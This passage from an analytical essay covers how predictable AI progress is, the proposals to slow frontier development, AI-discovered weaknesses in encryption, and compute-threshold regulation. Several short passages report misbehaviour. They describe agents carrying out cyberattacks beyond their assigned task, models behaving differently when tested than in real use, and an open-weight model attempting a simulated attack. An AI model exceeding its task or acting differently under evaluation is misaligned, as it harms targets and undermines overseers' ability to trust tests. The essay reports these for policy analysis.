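The conclusion depends heavily on the efficiency estimate. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year and research effort still triples, the threshold rises to 18%. If efficiency grows tenfold, the threshold falls to 7%, which the 9% estimate already exceeds. However, OpenAI's increased use of coding agents suggests that research effort now grows much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. In a research note (METR, 2026), researchers who also worked on the paper describe the calculation as very loose and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

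### How much AI helps its developers

The 9% estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and these vary widely. In METR's survey of technical workers, respondents said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview puts the multiple at about four. If each gain built up over 15 index points, a fourfold gain would be about 10% per point and a doubling about 5%. Neither reaches the 15% threshold, and only the fourfold gain comes near it.

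Anthropic's other figures concern code. Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding tool, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, and code output per person has risen eightfold. Research productivity has probably risen by less. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the researcher gets through only about 1.8 times as much work. Engineers may also write more code than they need when AI makes it easy.

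Naam's objection that benchmark trends overstate progress in real work applies here too. If he is right, AI will help with research less than the capabilities index implies, so the loop will be weaker.

A public contest to speed up the training of a small language model gives a more direct test. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, or about 4% per step. Contributors' estimates suggest that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, mostly on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models the already highly tuned program and a budget of up to $10,000, and the models found only small improvements.

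AI agents may do better where easy improvements remain. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares them to robots that can pick only the low-hanging fruit. When agents become more capable, they quickly find the improvements they previously couldn't, but progress slows again once those run out.

Cunningham and colleagues describe other ways in which an acceleration could fade. Suppose that AI can improve the half of a training process that is easy to test, while people have to improve the rest. Even if AI cut the cost of its half to zero, the total cost would only halve. There might also be too few people with good judgment about which ideas to try, or too little compute for experiments. Studies of how well more researchers can make up for limited experimental compute have been inconclusive.

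Even a lasting acceleration might not extend to most work. AI could become very good at tasks whose results a computer can check, including research on training methods, while improving more slowly at others. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

Money provides a second form of feedback. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and still better models. This loop doesn't require AI to do any research, and it clearly already operates at individual companies. Because growth in inputs depends partly on growth in capability, a disappointing generation of models could slow both.

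### Slowing down on purpose

Developers can also choose to slow the trend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. One reason, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, was that AI had begun to help build its successors. Another was an incident in which OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that companies need to slow down.

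On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for legislation, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail. Two of them would directly affect the speed of progress. One would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work, and would let a government agency extend the wait. The other would let regulators block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers such thresholds to limits on computing power but does not propose specific values.

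Anthropic has taken milder steps. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Smaller experiments continue and will make up for part of the lost time. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new leading model to improve the next one. Amodei describes the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

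A single delay that postponed everything by six weeks would barely show in the data. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would be about 21% lower on any given date than without the delay, which is well within METR's usual error bars.

A wait that applies to every new generation would matter more. The table assumes that each generation doubles the time horizon and takes four months to develop, and that work on the next one starts only after the full wait is over.

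| Wait per generation | Doubling time | Growth in time horizon over two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 64-fold |
| 14 days | 4.5 months | 42-fold |
| 60 days | 6 months | 16-fold |
| 90 days | 7 months | 11-fold |

A 90-day wait would thus return progress to METR's original seven-month trend. The real effect would be smaller, because people could keep working on the next model with older AI systems. But if AI eventually does most of the research, the effect would approach the figures in the table.

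Others want a far longer slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risks very small would take many years. He thinks a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement, because America's lead over China is much shorter. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

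### Why a few decisions can change the trend

Moore's law also depended on how much chipmakers chose to invest, but there were many of them, and when one fell behind, others could make up for it. If 100 equally important companies make independent decisions, their ups and downs largely cancel out, and the average varies only a tenth as much as a single company does.

The most capable AI models come from far fewer places. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. With only two leaders, there is little averaging, and each also responds to the other. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal for flexible limits on superintelligence within hours of Amodei's November essay.

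The effect of a delay therefore depends on what the rival does. If Anthropic waits alone, OpenAI may set the next record on the old schedule, and the trend will hardly change. If both wait, or a law makes them, the trend slows. Forecasters may also struggle to tell which is happening. Both companies promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they have not fully kept the promise, because they want to protect their trade secrets.

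Government actions, such as the Commerce Department's licensing order in June, add to the uncertainty. After Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called the essay's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

Forecasts can change these decisions. Amodei wants to slow down because he expects rapid progress, and if he persuades enough people, his forecast will prove too high. A forecast of rapid growth can also speed up progress if it leads investors to pay for more chips. Brute-force search was easier to predict partly because cryptographers who expected faster computers lengthened their keys, which did not slow the computers.

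Regulation could make some forecasts easier. A mandatory 90-day wait between generations would limit how quickly companies could use each model to build the next, and a forecaster could calculate its effect much as in the table. Until such a law passes, the forecaster has to guess whether it will pass, how strictly regulators would enforce it, and whether developers in other countries would follow.

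## What AI's discoveries about encryption change

So far we have treated AI and encryption as separate technologies, as the reply does. But in 2026 AI models began to find weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. If they keep finding them, forecasts about encryption will depend partly on forecasts about AI.

### What people expected

In February 2023, contributors to a NIST mailing list on post-quantum cryptography discussed what to do if AI learned to break ciphers, in a thread titled *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?* (2023). One contributor, Thomas Braun, suggested asking a future version of ChatGPT to design ciphers that only brute-force search could break. The thread's title suggests that the danger seemed remote, but a single thread is weak evidence of what the field expected.

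Schneier distinguishes the mathematics of encryption from the systems around it. This distinction fits the reassuring expectation that AI would find flaws in software while well-designed ciphers would remain secure. At first, that is what happened. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in OpenSSL and wolfSSL, two code libraries that many programs use for encryption. Programmers can fix such flaws with an update, and the ciphers remain sound.

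Pimpale warned in September that AI-assisted mathematics might break public-key encryption. Minicrypt is cryptographers' name for a world where ordinary ciphers are secure but public-key encryption is impossible. Nobody has proved that we don't live in it. If we do, two people who already share a key can still write to each other secretly, but a shopper and an online store with no prior contact cannot easily agree on a key.

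### The attacks of July 2026

By then AI had weakened one public-key design. HAWK is a digital signature method that NIST was considering as a post-quantum standard. Anthropic reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Mythos Preview improved the best-known attack on it in 60 hours, "effectively cutting its key strength in half".

Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, so halving the strength cuts the attacker's work by far more than half. Going from 128 bits to 64, for example, would divide the work by 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19.

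Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real cipher. Researchers study weakened versions to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. In the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptographer calls the HAWK and AES results "very different in quality", but acknowledges that specialists may disagree. Neither result affected systems in use.

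*Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026), a blog post by Entrust, which sells encryption products, calls the discovery good news for post-quantum cryptography. NIST invites attacks on candidates so that weak ones, like SIKE, fail before anyone depends on them. But human reviewers had missed HAWK's flaw for two years, which makes it more plausible that approved systems have similar flaws.

### What Anthropic showed about lattices

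On 30 November Anthropic published a result about mathematics that two NIST standards depend on. The standards are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

ML-KEM depends on a lattice problem called learning with errors. Someone chooses a secret list of numbers *s*, multiplies it by a public table of random numbers *A*, adds small random errors *e*, and publishes *A* and

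*b* = *A* × *s* + *e*

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed number. Anyone could recover *s* with school algebra if there were no errors, but each step of the algebra combines and enlarges the errors until they hide the answer.

A fully random table would be large and slow to use, so ML-KEM's table has a structure. It consists of 256-by-256 blocks, each determined by 256 numbers. The middle security level has nine blocks, so 2,304 numbers determine all 589,824 entries. This structure makes the standard practical, but it also gives attackers a pattern to exploit.

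Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that exploits such patterns. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it eventually grows far more slowly than an exponential. The table compares two hypothetical attacks on a problem of size *n*, one taking 2^(*n*/4) steps and the other taking 2^((log₂ *n*)³) steps.

| Size *n* | Exponential attack | Quasi-polynomial attack |
|---|---|---|
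| 256 | 2^64 | 2^512 |
| 1,024 | 2^256 | 2^1,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,728 |
| 16,384 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,744 |
| 65,536 | 2^16,384 | 2^4,096 |

The quasi-polynomial attack is better at the largest sizes but far slower at 256. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its algorithm is also "dramatically slower than the methods that already exist" at real key sizes.

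### How outside cryptographers judged it

On 16 November, Anthropic showed its results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 independent cryptographers. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports the group's assessment that even 2^1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks need less computation, and even those are far from feasible.

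The algorithm also gains its advantage only as the blocks get larger. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size at 256 and add blocks to increase security. Anthropic reported no new attack for ordinary computers and none on lattices without the special structure. Its other three papers increased its confidence in these unstructured lattices, which are slower to use. IT-Administrator also mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and build on a mathematical result from OpenAI. Their running time grows only slightly more slowly than an exponential.

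The attack would need a quantum computer with billions of reliable qubits, according to Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers*, while today's largest machines have a few thousand error-prone ones. Anyone with such a machine could easily break RSA, which Anthropic's papers don't affect. The review group advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum methods, because waiting would leave them dependent on systems that are much easier for a quantum computer to break.

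Reactions to the papers differed. Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure company, called the release a "nothingburger". Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point called it "a genuine scientific milestone" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. Both can be right, since Mumtaz was judging the practical effect and Tal the mathematics.

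Anthropic called its result "a limited signal" that people might find weaknesses in structured lattices, and said its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen. The review group expects the attack to improve soon, but doesn't know whether it will ever become practical against real systems. For comparison, twelve years passed between the first published shortcut for attacking SHA-1 and the first pair of different files with the same SHA-1 hash. The gap could be shorter for structured lattices, or a practical attack might never come.

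Anthropic published computer-checked proofs of its results, which make a mathematical mistake less likely. But the proofs don't settle what the results mean for security, as Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When*. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, told the *Wall Street Journal* that such findings are hard to verify because the quantum computers they require don't exist yet.

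Speculation before the release went much further than the result. On 26 November, *Nature* ran a story about a possible breakthrough, and three days later an Anthropic engineer posted an unexplained link to the review group's website. Some people feared that AI had broken the encryption that protects banks and messaging apps. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle".

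### The undisclosed findings of 2 December

Two days after Anthropic's release, the US government announced that AI companies had made discoveries about encryption, but would not describe them. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) called these discoveries and possible advances in quantum computing a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information.

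The same day, the NSA, the National Cyber Director's office and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) said in a joint statement that the discoveries affected "some cryptography currently in use" but did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" to it.

These statements don't necessarily contradict each other. A weakness can be significant even if it takes years to turn into a usable attack. The agencies denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread, so an immediate threat to a few systems would fit their wording. The NSA wrote of a significant threat from AI and quantum computing together, so we can't tell how much of the danger it attributed to AI.

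Officials did not name the affected algorithms or the companies that made the discoveries. A US official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published (the article appears in Hindustan Times as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). On 4 December, InfoCom's *Η NSA ζητεί άμεση επιτάχυνση της μετάβασης στη μετακβαντική κρυπτογραφία* (2026) still described the affected systems as unspecified.

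*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes a few clues in the NSA's technical guidance. The agency told operators to remove several methods widely used to secure websites, sign software and run cryptocurrencies. That reveals little, because none of these methods is approved for national security systems anyway. The NSA left its lattice-based standards unchanged and suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't yet move to post-quantum methods. It probably wouldn't have suggested RSA if it expected someone to factor numbers of that size soon, though it might also have avoided changes that would reveal what it knew.

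*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that the experts Geller consulted saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But the lack of public evidence is only mildly reassuring while the findings stay secret. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography developer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that such a statement from the NSA was "not business as usual".

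The agencies also pointed to AI's success with unsolved problems in mathematics, without naming any result. Such success doesn't automatically break ciphers, because an attacker needs a fast method and a proof may not provide one. The reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, if it stands, won't by itself make factoring faster, because attackers can already run methods whose analysis assumes the hypothesis is true.

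Knodel makes a similar point about P versus NP, the unsolved question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. She writes that even if the answer were yes, the effect on encryption would depend on how efficiently anyone could solve such problems in practice.

### Deadlines for replacing old encryption

Before the November and December announcements, governments had set deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography. When the NSA announced new measures in the autumn, it presented them as a response to quantum computing. In December it cited AI's discoveries as another reason to hurry.

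| Deadline | Systems | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | US national security systems | New purchases must use the NSA's approved post-quantum algorithms |
| 2030 | US national security systems | Owners must retire older systems that don't meet this standard |
| End of 2030 | The US government's most important other systems | Post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys |
| End of 2031 | The same systems | Post-quantum digital signatures |
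| 2035 | Remaining US government systems | Complete the move |

Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends finishing plans by 2028, moving high-priority systems by 2031 and completing the transition by 2035. The centre did not change these dates after Anthropic's announcement.

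Meeting a deadline doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. If an agency uses RSA to protect a file in 2034 and the file must stay secret for 15 years, RSA has to remain unbroken until 2049. The possibility of a mathematical break therefore matters long before any break occurs.

### Whether encryption inherits AI's uncertainty

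Encryption may now be as hard to forecast as AI. Suppose a public-key system has a 2% chance each year of being broken by a new mathematical idea. It has an 82% chance of surviving ten years. If AI raises the yearly risk to 20%, that chance falls to 11%. Someone who can't predict how good AI will become at finding such ideas doesn't know which figure to use.

But this calculation assumes there is always a flaw to find. If a system has none, searching harder won't break it, and a thorough search that finds nothing is a reason to trust it more. Suppose we think a system has a 20% chance of having a serious flaw, and that an AI search would find 90% of such flaws. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a serious flaw drops to about 2.4%. AI could therefore break many ciphers in a short time and leave the rest better tested than any before them.

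That would require AI companies to publish their failed attacks and how much effort each took. Free Press Journal, summarizing the experts it quotes, writes that companies will need to do this. A failed search by one model would also be less reassuring once a much more capable model appeared.

A second possible conclusion is that little has changed in principle. Mathematical surprises were always the least predictable part of encryption, and Knodel writes that cryptographers design their systems with eventual failure in mind. The usual remedy, called crypto-agility, is to build systems so that engineers can replace one algorithm without rebuilding everything else. In MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, Yaroslav Rosomakho of the security company Zscaler suggests measuring readiness by how quickly an organisation can respond when the recommended algorithms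 change.

The review group also recommends hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both. A hybrid can need little extra data. Patton and Schwabe (2025), in *Prepping for post-quantum*, report that agreeing on a key takes 2,272 bytes of communication with the middle version of ML-KEM and 64 bytes with a modern elliptic-curve method. Using both adds less than 3% to the data that ML-KEM needs alone.

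If each method had a 10% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, there would be only a 1% chance of both failing. AI makes independence less likely, because a model that can break one method may also be able to break the other. A large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve half, leaving only ML-KEM. This is one reason the review group wants NIST to standardise more methods based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient.

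Some equipment is hard to protect in this way. InfoCom explains that the algorithms that check a device's built-in software may be difficult or impossible to change after purchase, so owners may have to replace the device. Old software also causes delays when each application comes with its own encryption code, because an organisation has to update every copy separately.

The published evidence fits the second conclusion better. Mythos Preview weakened HAWK before it became a standard, and Anthropic's November result left ML-KEM and ML-DSA usable. Replacing algorithms only works, though, if it happens faster than new attacks appear. The US government has given itself about nine years, from 2026 to 2035, to replace algorithms it already knows a quantum computer could break. If AI led to serious breaks every few years, that pace would be far too slow. The recent published attacks on public-key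 designs are too few to estimate a rate, and nobody outside the government and the companies knows whether the undisclosed findings would add to them.

AI played no part in breaking ciphers during the 1990s fight over export controls, so these discoveries don't change how encryption behaved then. But anyone who now calls public-key encryption stable is also predicting what AI will be able to do.

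## Whether to plan as if AI progress were unpredictable

Governments have to choose AI policies before anyone knows which growth curve AI capabilities will follow. If they plan as if progress were unpredictable, they choose policies that would still make sense if the forecasts were wrong, and accept that some of the effort may prove unnecessary.

### The case for assuming unpredictability

Some past forecasts of AI overestimated progress and others underestimated it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the broadest official assessment of the field, gives three scenarios instead of a single forecast. Governments commissioned it after a summit at Bletchley, and more than 100 experts contributed. The law firm Wiggin quotes its conclusion that by 2030 progress could plausibly "slow or plateau", continue at current rates or "accelerate dramatically". A shortage of data or energy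 could slow progress, and AI that does AI research could speed it up. Another law firm, Trowers & Hamlins, traces these scenarios to work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Suppose the longest time horizon is 40 hours at the end of 2026. At the end of 2030, it would still be 40 hours if progress stopped, more than two years of work if it doubled every seven months, and about 80 years of work if it doubled every four months. A law passed now might have to suit any of these outcomes.

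Legislatures can't easily correct a bad guess. Winter and Bullock point out that only 27 bills became US law in 2023, and that regulations tend to stay in place once industries have adapted to them. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote to control home taping. Personal computers made the law mostly obsolete almost at once.

Waiting for certainty also has a downside, because governments need years to recruit experts, set up secure testing and write flexible rules. Suppose this takes three years. In that period, a time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 35-fold, and one that doubles every four months grows 512-fold. Governments would have reason to start early even if the trend were perfectly predictable, and uncertainty about the rate adds the risk that they start too late without knowing it.

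Winter and Bullock call their answer "radical optionality". Governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They recommend that governments:

- require AI companies to report safety information, some of it publicly and some only to officials
- protect employees who warn the government of serious dangers
- hire more technical experts than current rules require
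- test leading models and help companies guard them against theft

These measures would burden companies very little. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months.

Winter and Bullock think governments should be willing to spend an "almost unlimited" amount on such preparation. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted is still worth its cost if it has a 5% chance of improving the outcome. This argument works only if the benefit is enormous and the measure does no harm. A similar argument could justify spending on almost any precaution against a large enough disaster. The cheaper measures can be justified without this argument, since an email every few months is worth sending even if the danger is fairly unlikely.

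Preparation can do harm if a government misuses its new powers. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers off their list for this reason. They write that, in one dispute, the US Department of War appeared to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation by using powers meant for foreign adversaries.

### Amodei's case for acting on the trend

Amodei agrees that legislation is slow but thinks the direction of AI is clear enough to act on. If the scaling laws hold for another year or two, he expects AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wants the government to regulate leading models as it regulates aircraft. Developers would have to submit these models to technical tests and audits, and officials could block or reverse the release of any that failed.

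Keeping every option open wastes time if we know where AI is going, but lawmakers can't tell from a predictable trend in average capability which danger will come next. Amodei acknowledges a high risk in 2023 and 2024 that safety laws would burden companies and still miss the most important dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required disclosure, which he describes as preserving optionality.

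His main evidence that stricter rules are now justified is Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find and exploit software flaws. People have already observed this ability, so the case for regulating it doesn't depend on extrapolating a trend. The trend is a reason to prepare for further dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but it doesn't provide enough detail to write all the rules in advance.

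### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think the pace of AI research matters much less than how fast people put AI to use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organisations need decades to absorb a technology such as electricity. Factories gained little productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

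Safety concerns slow adoption further. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the illness first. Failures like this make hospitals cautious. If adoption is this slow, people will have time to adapt even to a sudden jump in capability.

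Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to build resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They propose four groups of measures, three of which would help however AI develops: protecting institutions such as the free press, building technical expertise in government, and setting up defences such as early-warning systems. The fourth includes encouraging competition and open-weight models. They admit this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

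In their reply to Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they contrast resilience with "extraordinary" controls. A control is more extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has shown harm, falls on companies that did not cause the harm directly, or bypasses the normal democratic process. They object that a ban on spreading dangerous models is a single barrier. If someone finds a cheaper way to train such models, the ban fails, and a country that relied on it has no other defence.

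Slow adoption gives little protection against deliberate attacks, because criminals don't have to reorganise a business before they can use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

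The same case also supports resilience, since only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Attackers who use AI have so far mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. Fixing these would help against any attacker. But resilience requires many agencies and companies to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have done little so far. Because these institutions are slow, resilience also needs an early start.

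### Why the two objections conflict

Amodei, Narayanan and Kapoor all give reasons not to treat uncertainty about AI's progress as decisive, but Amodei's view of AI is nearly the opposite of the other two's. He expects it to change society within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to take decades, and they reject the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. If Amodei is right, resilience that takes decades to build will come too late. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, licensing AI like aircraft could concentrate the industry in a few companies for little benefit. Anyone who says both that the trend is clear and that there is plenty of time has to explain what view of AI supports both claims.

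They still agree on several policies. Amodei has supported disclosure laws, and Narayanan and Kapoor want transparency requirements, whistleblower protection and more expertise in government. All of these are close to Winter and Bullock's proposals, and governments can adopt them without settling how predictable AI is. The disagreement matters most for rules that stop companies from training or releasing a model.

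### Export limits on key length

The simplest way to decide which models such rules cover is to set a fixed numerical threshold. The encryption controls used key length. From 1992, American companies could easily get permission to export software with 40-bit keys, but usually not with longer ones.

The limit soon left users with very little protection. In 1995 a French student found a 40-bit key in eight days on borrowed computers, and in January 1997 a student at Berkeley found one in three and a half hours. That month, the government began to let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that would give officials access to spare keys. In July 1998 EFF's machine found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. In September the government announced that it would drop the requirement to develop such systems.

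Freethink's *Governing AGI* recounts that software companies disliked maintaining a weak version to sell abroad and a strong one to sell at home, so the weak version became the global default. Foreign companies could sell stronger products, and Vermeer finds some evidence that American companies lost market share to competitors in countries without the same restrictions.

The United States tried to get other countries to apply similar limits. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) describes how the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed in 1998 to cover encryption above a certain key length. But each member decides how to apply the group's agreements, and no member can veto another's exports. In January 2000, the United States allowed companies to export most consumer products with keys of any length after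 a single review. Later that year, the European Union abolished controls on encryption trade among its members, and the United States relaxed its rules for exports to those countries.

Officials could have raised the 40-bit limit on a schedule, since everyone knew roughly how fast computers were improving. Adding one bit every 18 months from 1992, in line with Moore's law, would have brought it to about 45 bits by 2000. This would have kept the cost of breaking an exported key roughly constant, but a hobbyist could afford that cost from early on, so the limit would have stayed too low to protect users.

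### Limits on training compute

AI laws use training compute in a similar way, though they set a threshold above which duties begin. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer must then assess the model's dangers and report serious incidents, among other duties.

In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the government abandoned a proposed rule that set out detailed reporting requirements. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use the same threshold to define the models they cover.

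A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated because developers use more compute each year, so more models cross it. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a developer whose largest model is at a tenth of the threshold will reach it in about 18 months. Freethink writes that AI has already "zoomed by" 10^26 operations.

Training methods also become more efficient, so a model below the threshold can do what once required a model above it. The table applies three of the efficiency estimates discussed earlier to a capability that initially takes 10^26 operations to produce.

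| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3 × 10^25 | 5.7 years |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 1 year |

At the middle rate, a model trained just below the legal threshold of 10^26 would score about 21 points higher on Epoch AI's index after three years, if the past relationship between effective compute and the index continues. That is slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so an unchanged threshold would exempt far more capable models.

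Models also improve when they use more compute to answer a question. According to Computer Weekly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits this technique with improving capabilities over the past year. A limit on training compute doesn't restrict compute used this way.

Limits on cost have similar problems. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 to regulate models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. Winter and Bullock report that the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, but the model would still have fallen far below the law's threshold, and changing the threshold would have required a new law.

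Compute alone is a poor measure of danger, but it remains a useful first filter because a developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test.

### Rules that can change

If the trend is predictable, regulators can revise a threshold on a schedule. The AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold as technology improves. California requires an agency to review the state's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. Winter and Bullock prefer to let an agency set the definition, though they acknowledge that this gives unelected officials more power.

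A schedule for lowering a compute threshold depends on an estimate of how fast efficiency improves. If a regulator lowers the threshold threefold each year but efficiency improves tenfold each year, the threshold will be about 11 times too high after two years. But a threshold that fell faster would soon cover many small companies and universities whose models are harmless.

When AI is clearly improving but the rate is uncertain, duties that depend on measured abilities work better than duties tied to dates. Winter and Bullock call these "if-then commitments". For example, a developer might have to strengthen its security once its model can carry out a cyberattack of a specified difficulty. The rule takes effect whether that happens in 2027 or 2032, so nobody has to forecast the date.

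Such rules need frequent and reliable tests. If a developer tests its models every six months and abilities double every four months, a model could reach almost three times the trigger level before anyone notices. A regulator could set the trigger three times lower to be safe, but that would impose duties on models still well below the dangerous level. Guarding against forecasting errors is less burdensome in cipher design, where the same margin takes less than two extra key bits, which users would never notice.

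The tests can also mislead. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) warns that models can behave differently depending on whether they are in a test or in real use. A developer might then judge a model safer than it is.

Neither a schedule nor a trigger would catch a sudden ability that nobody thought to test for. The best protection then is a safeguard that people can replace quickly, which is the goal of crypto-agility in encryption. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter, restrict access or withdraw the model. Anthropic withdrew a model in June, though customers in allied countries lost access without warning.

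Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it. In July 2026 British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times.

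For models like this, the replaceable safeguards have to be outside the model. A company can update vulnerable software, and a laboratory that makes DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend both measures.

### Why the encryption controls failed

Vermeer blames the failure of encryption controls on lost consensus and the ease of copying software, not on rapid growth. If Vermeer is right, AI's growth is not in itself a reason to expect controls on AI to fail too.

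The consensus had taken work to build. In the 1970s the National Security Agency tried to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research, and someone at the agency warned the organisers of a scientific conference that it might break export law. After a public outcry and hearings in Congress, the agency began talking in 1979 to universities, which came to accept that some research needed a security review, within limits. Over the next two decades, companies felt shut out of decisions about a technology they increasingly needed, and the consensus collapsed.

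The growing use of encryption played a part in this. Ruohonen and Kimppa, drawing on earlier work by Diffie and the security researcher Susan Landau, also mention the end of the Cold War, deregulation and globalisation. Even if computers had stopped improving in 1992, people could still have copied strong encryption software, and the courts would still have had to decide whether publishing code was protected speech.

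Controls can last when they apply to something physical, as those on nuclear weapons have. President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have such weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them. Knowledge of how to build a bomb spread, but inspectors concentrated on materials and tests they could monitor.

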